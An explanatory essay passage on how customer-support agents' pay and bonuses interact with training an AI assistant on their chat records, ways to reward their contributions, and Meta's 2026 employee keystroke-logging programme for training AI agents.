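All of this depends on skilled people continuing to work out their own solutions, and their pay may give them little reason to. According to managers at the support firm, bonuses made up roughly 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay and usually depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Suppose an agent spends an extra half hour finding a fix that saves colleagues three minutes in each of 200 chats. The fix saves the firm ten hours of work but puts the agent half an hour behind on the chats-per-hour target.

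Sharing the fix could cost the agent money later. The managers thought the assistant had probably increased bonuses, but warned that firms often raise targets when too many people meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours. If customers don't ask for more help as the service improves, an assistant trained on the experts' records may reduce demand for people who do their job.

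Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers might be paid for contributing to a model's training. Wages alone don't give workers a reason to spend half an hour on a new fix, even if, as an employer could argue, they already cover the work and any records of it. That argument may settle who owns the chats, depending on the contract and the law.

The harder objection is that nobody knows how to price one person's contribution. A developer could retrain the model without an agent's chats and see how much worse it gets, but this is expensive and can mislead. If three agents all know the same fix, removing any one agent's chats changes nothing, so each appears to have contributed nothing. Paying for unusual replies would reward agents for ignoring good suggestions. A better scheme would probably pay a bonus when an agent solves a type of problem on which the assistant keeps failing and colleagues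 then reuse the solution successfully. Employers could also pay experts for time spent improving the suggestions. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already give skilled workers this task. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't test whether any of these schemes works.

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on records of what its employees type and click, collected by software named the Model Capability Initiative. Meta wanted real examples of people using computers so that its AI agents could learn everyday tasks, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the plan. Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have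 heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that the company would grant every request. Later in June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, reported that Meta would pause the programme for an unknown period because of security concerns.

Those concessions gave workers some control over the recording. Paying them for it is a separate matter, but both can affect whose work a model learns from. If the most skilled people are the most likely to ask for an exemption, the model will learn mainly from everyone else. Paying those workers to take part might then be cheaper than making up for their absence with labels and weights.
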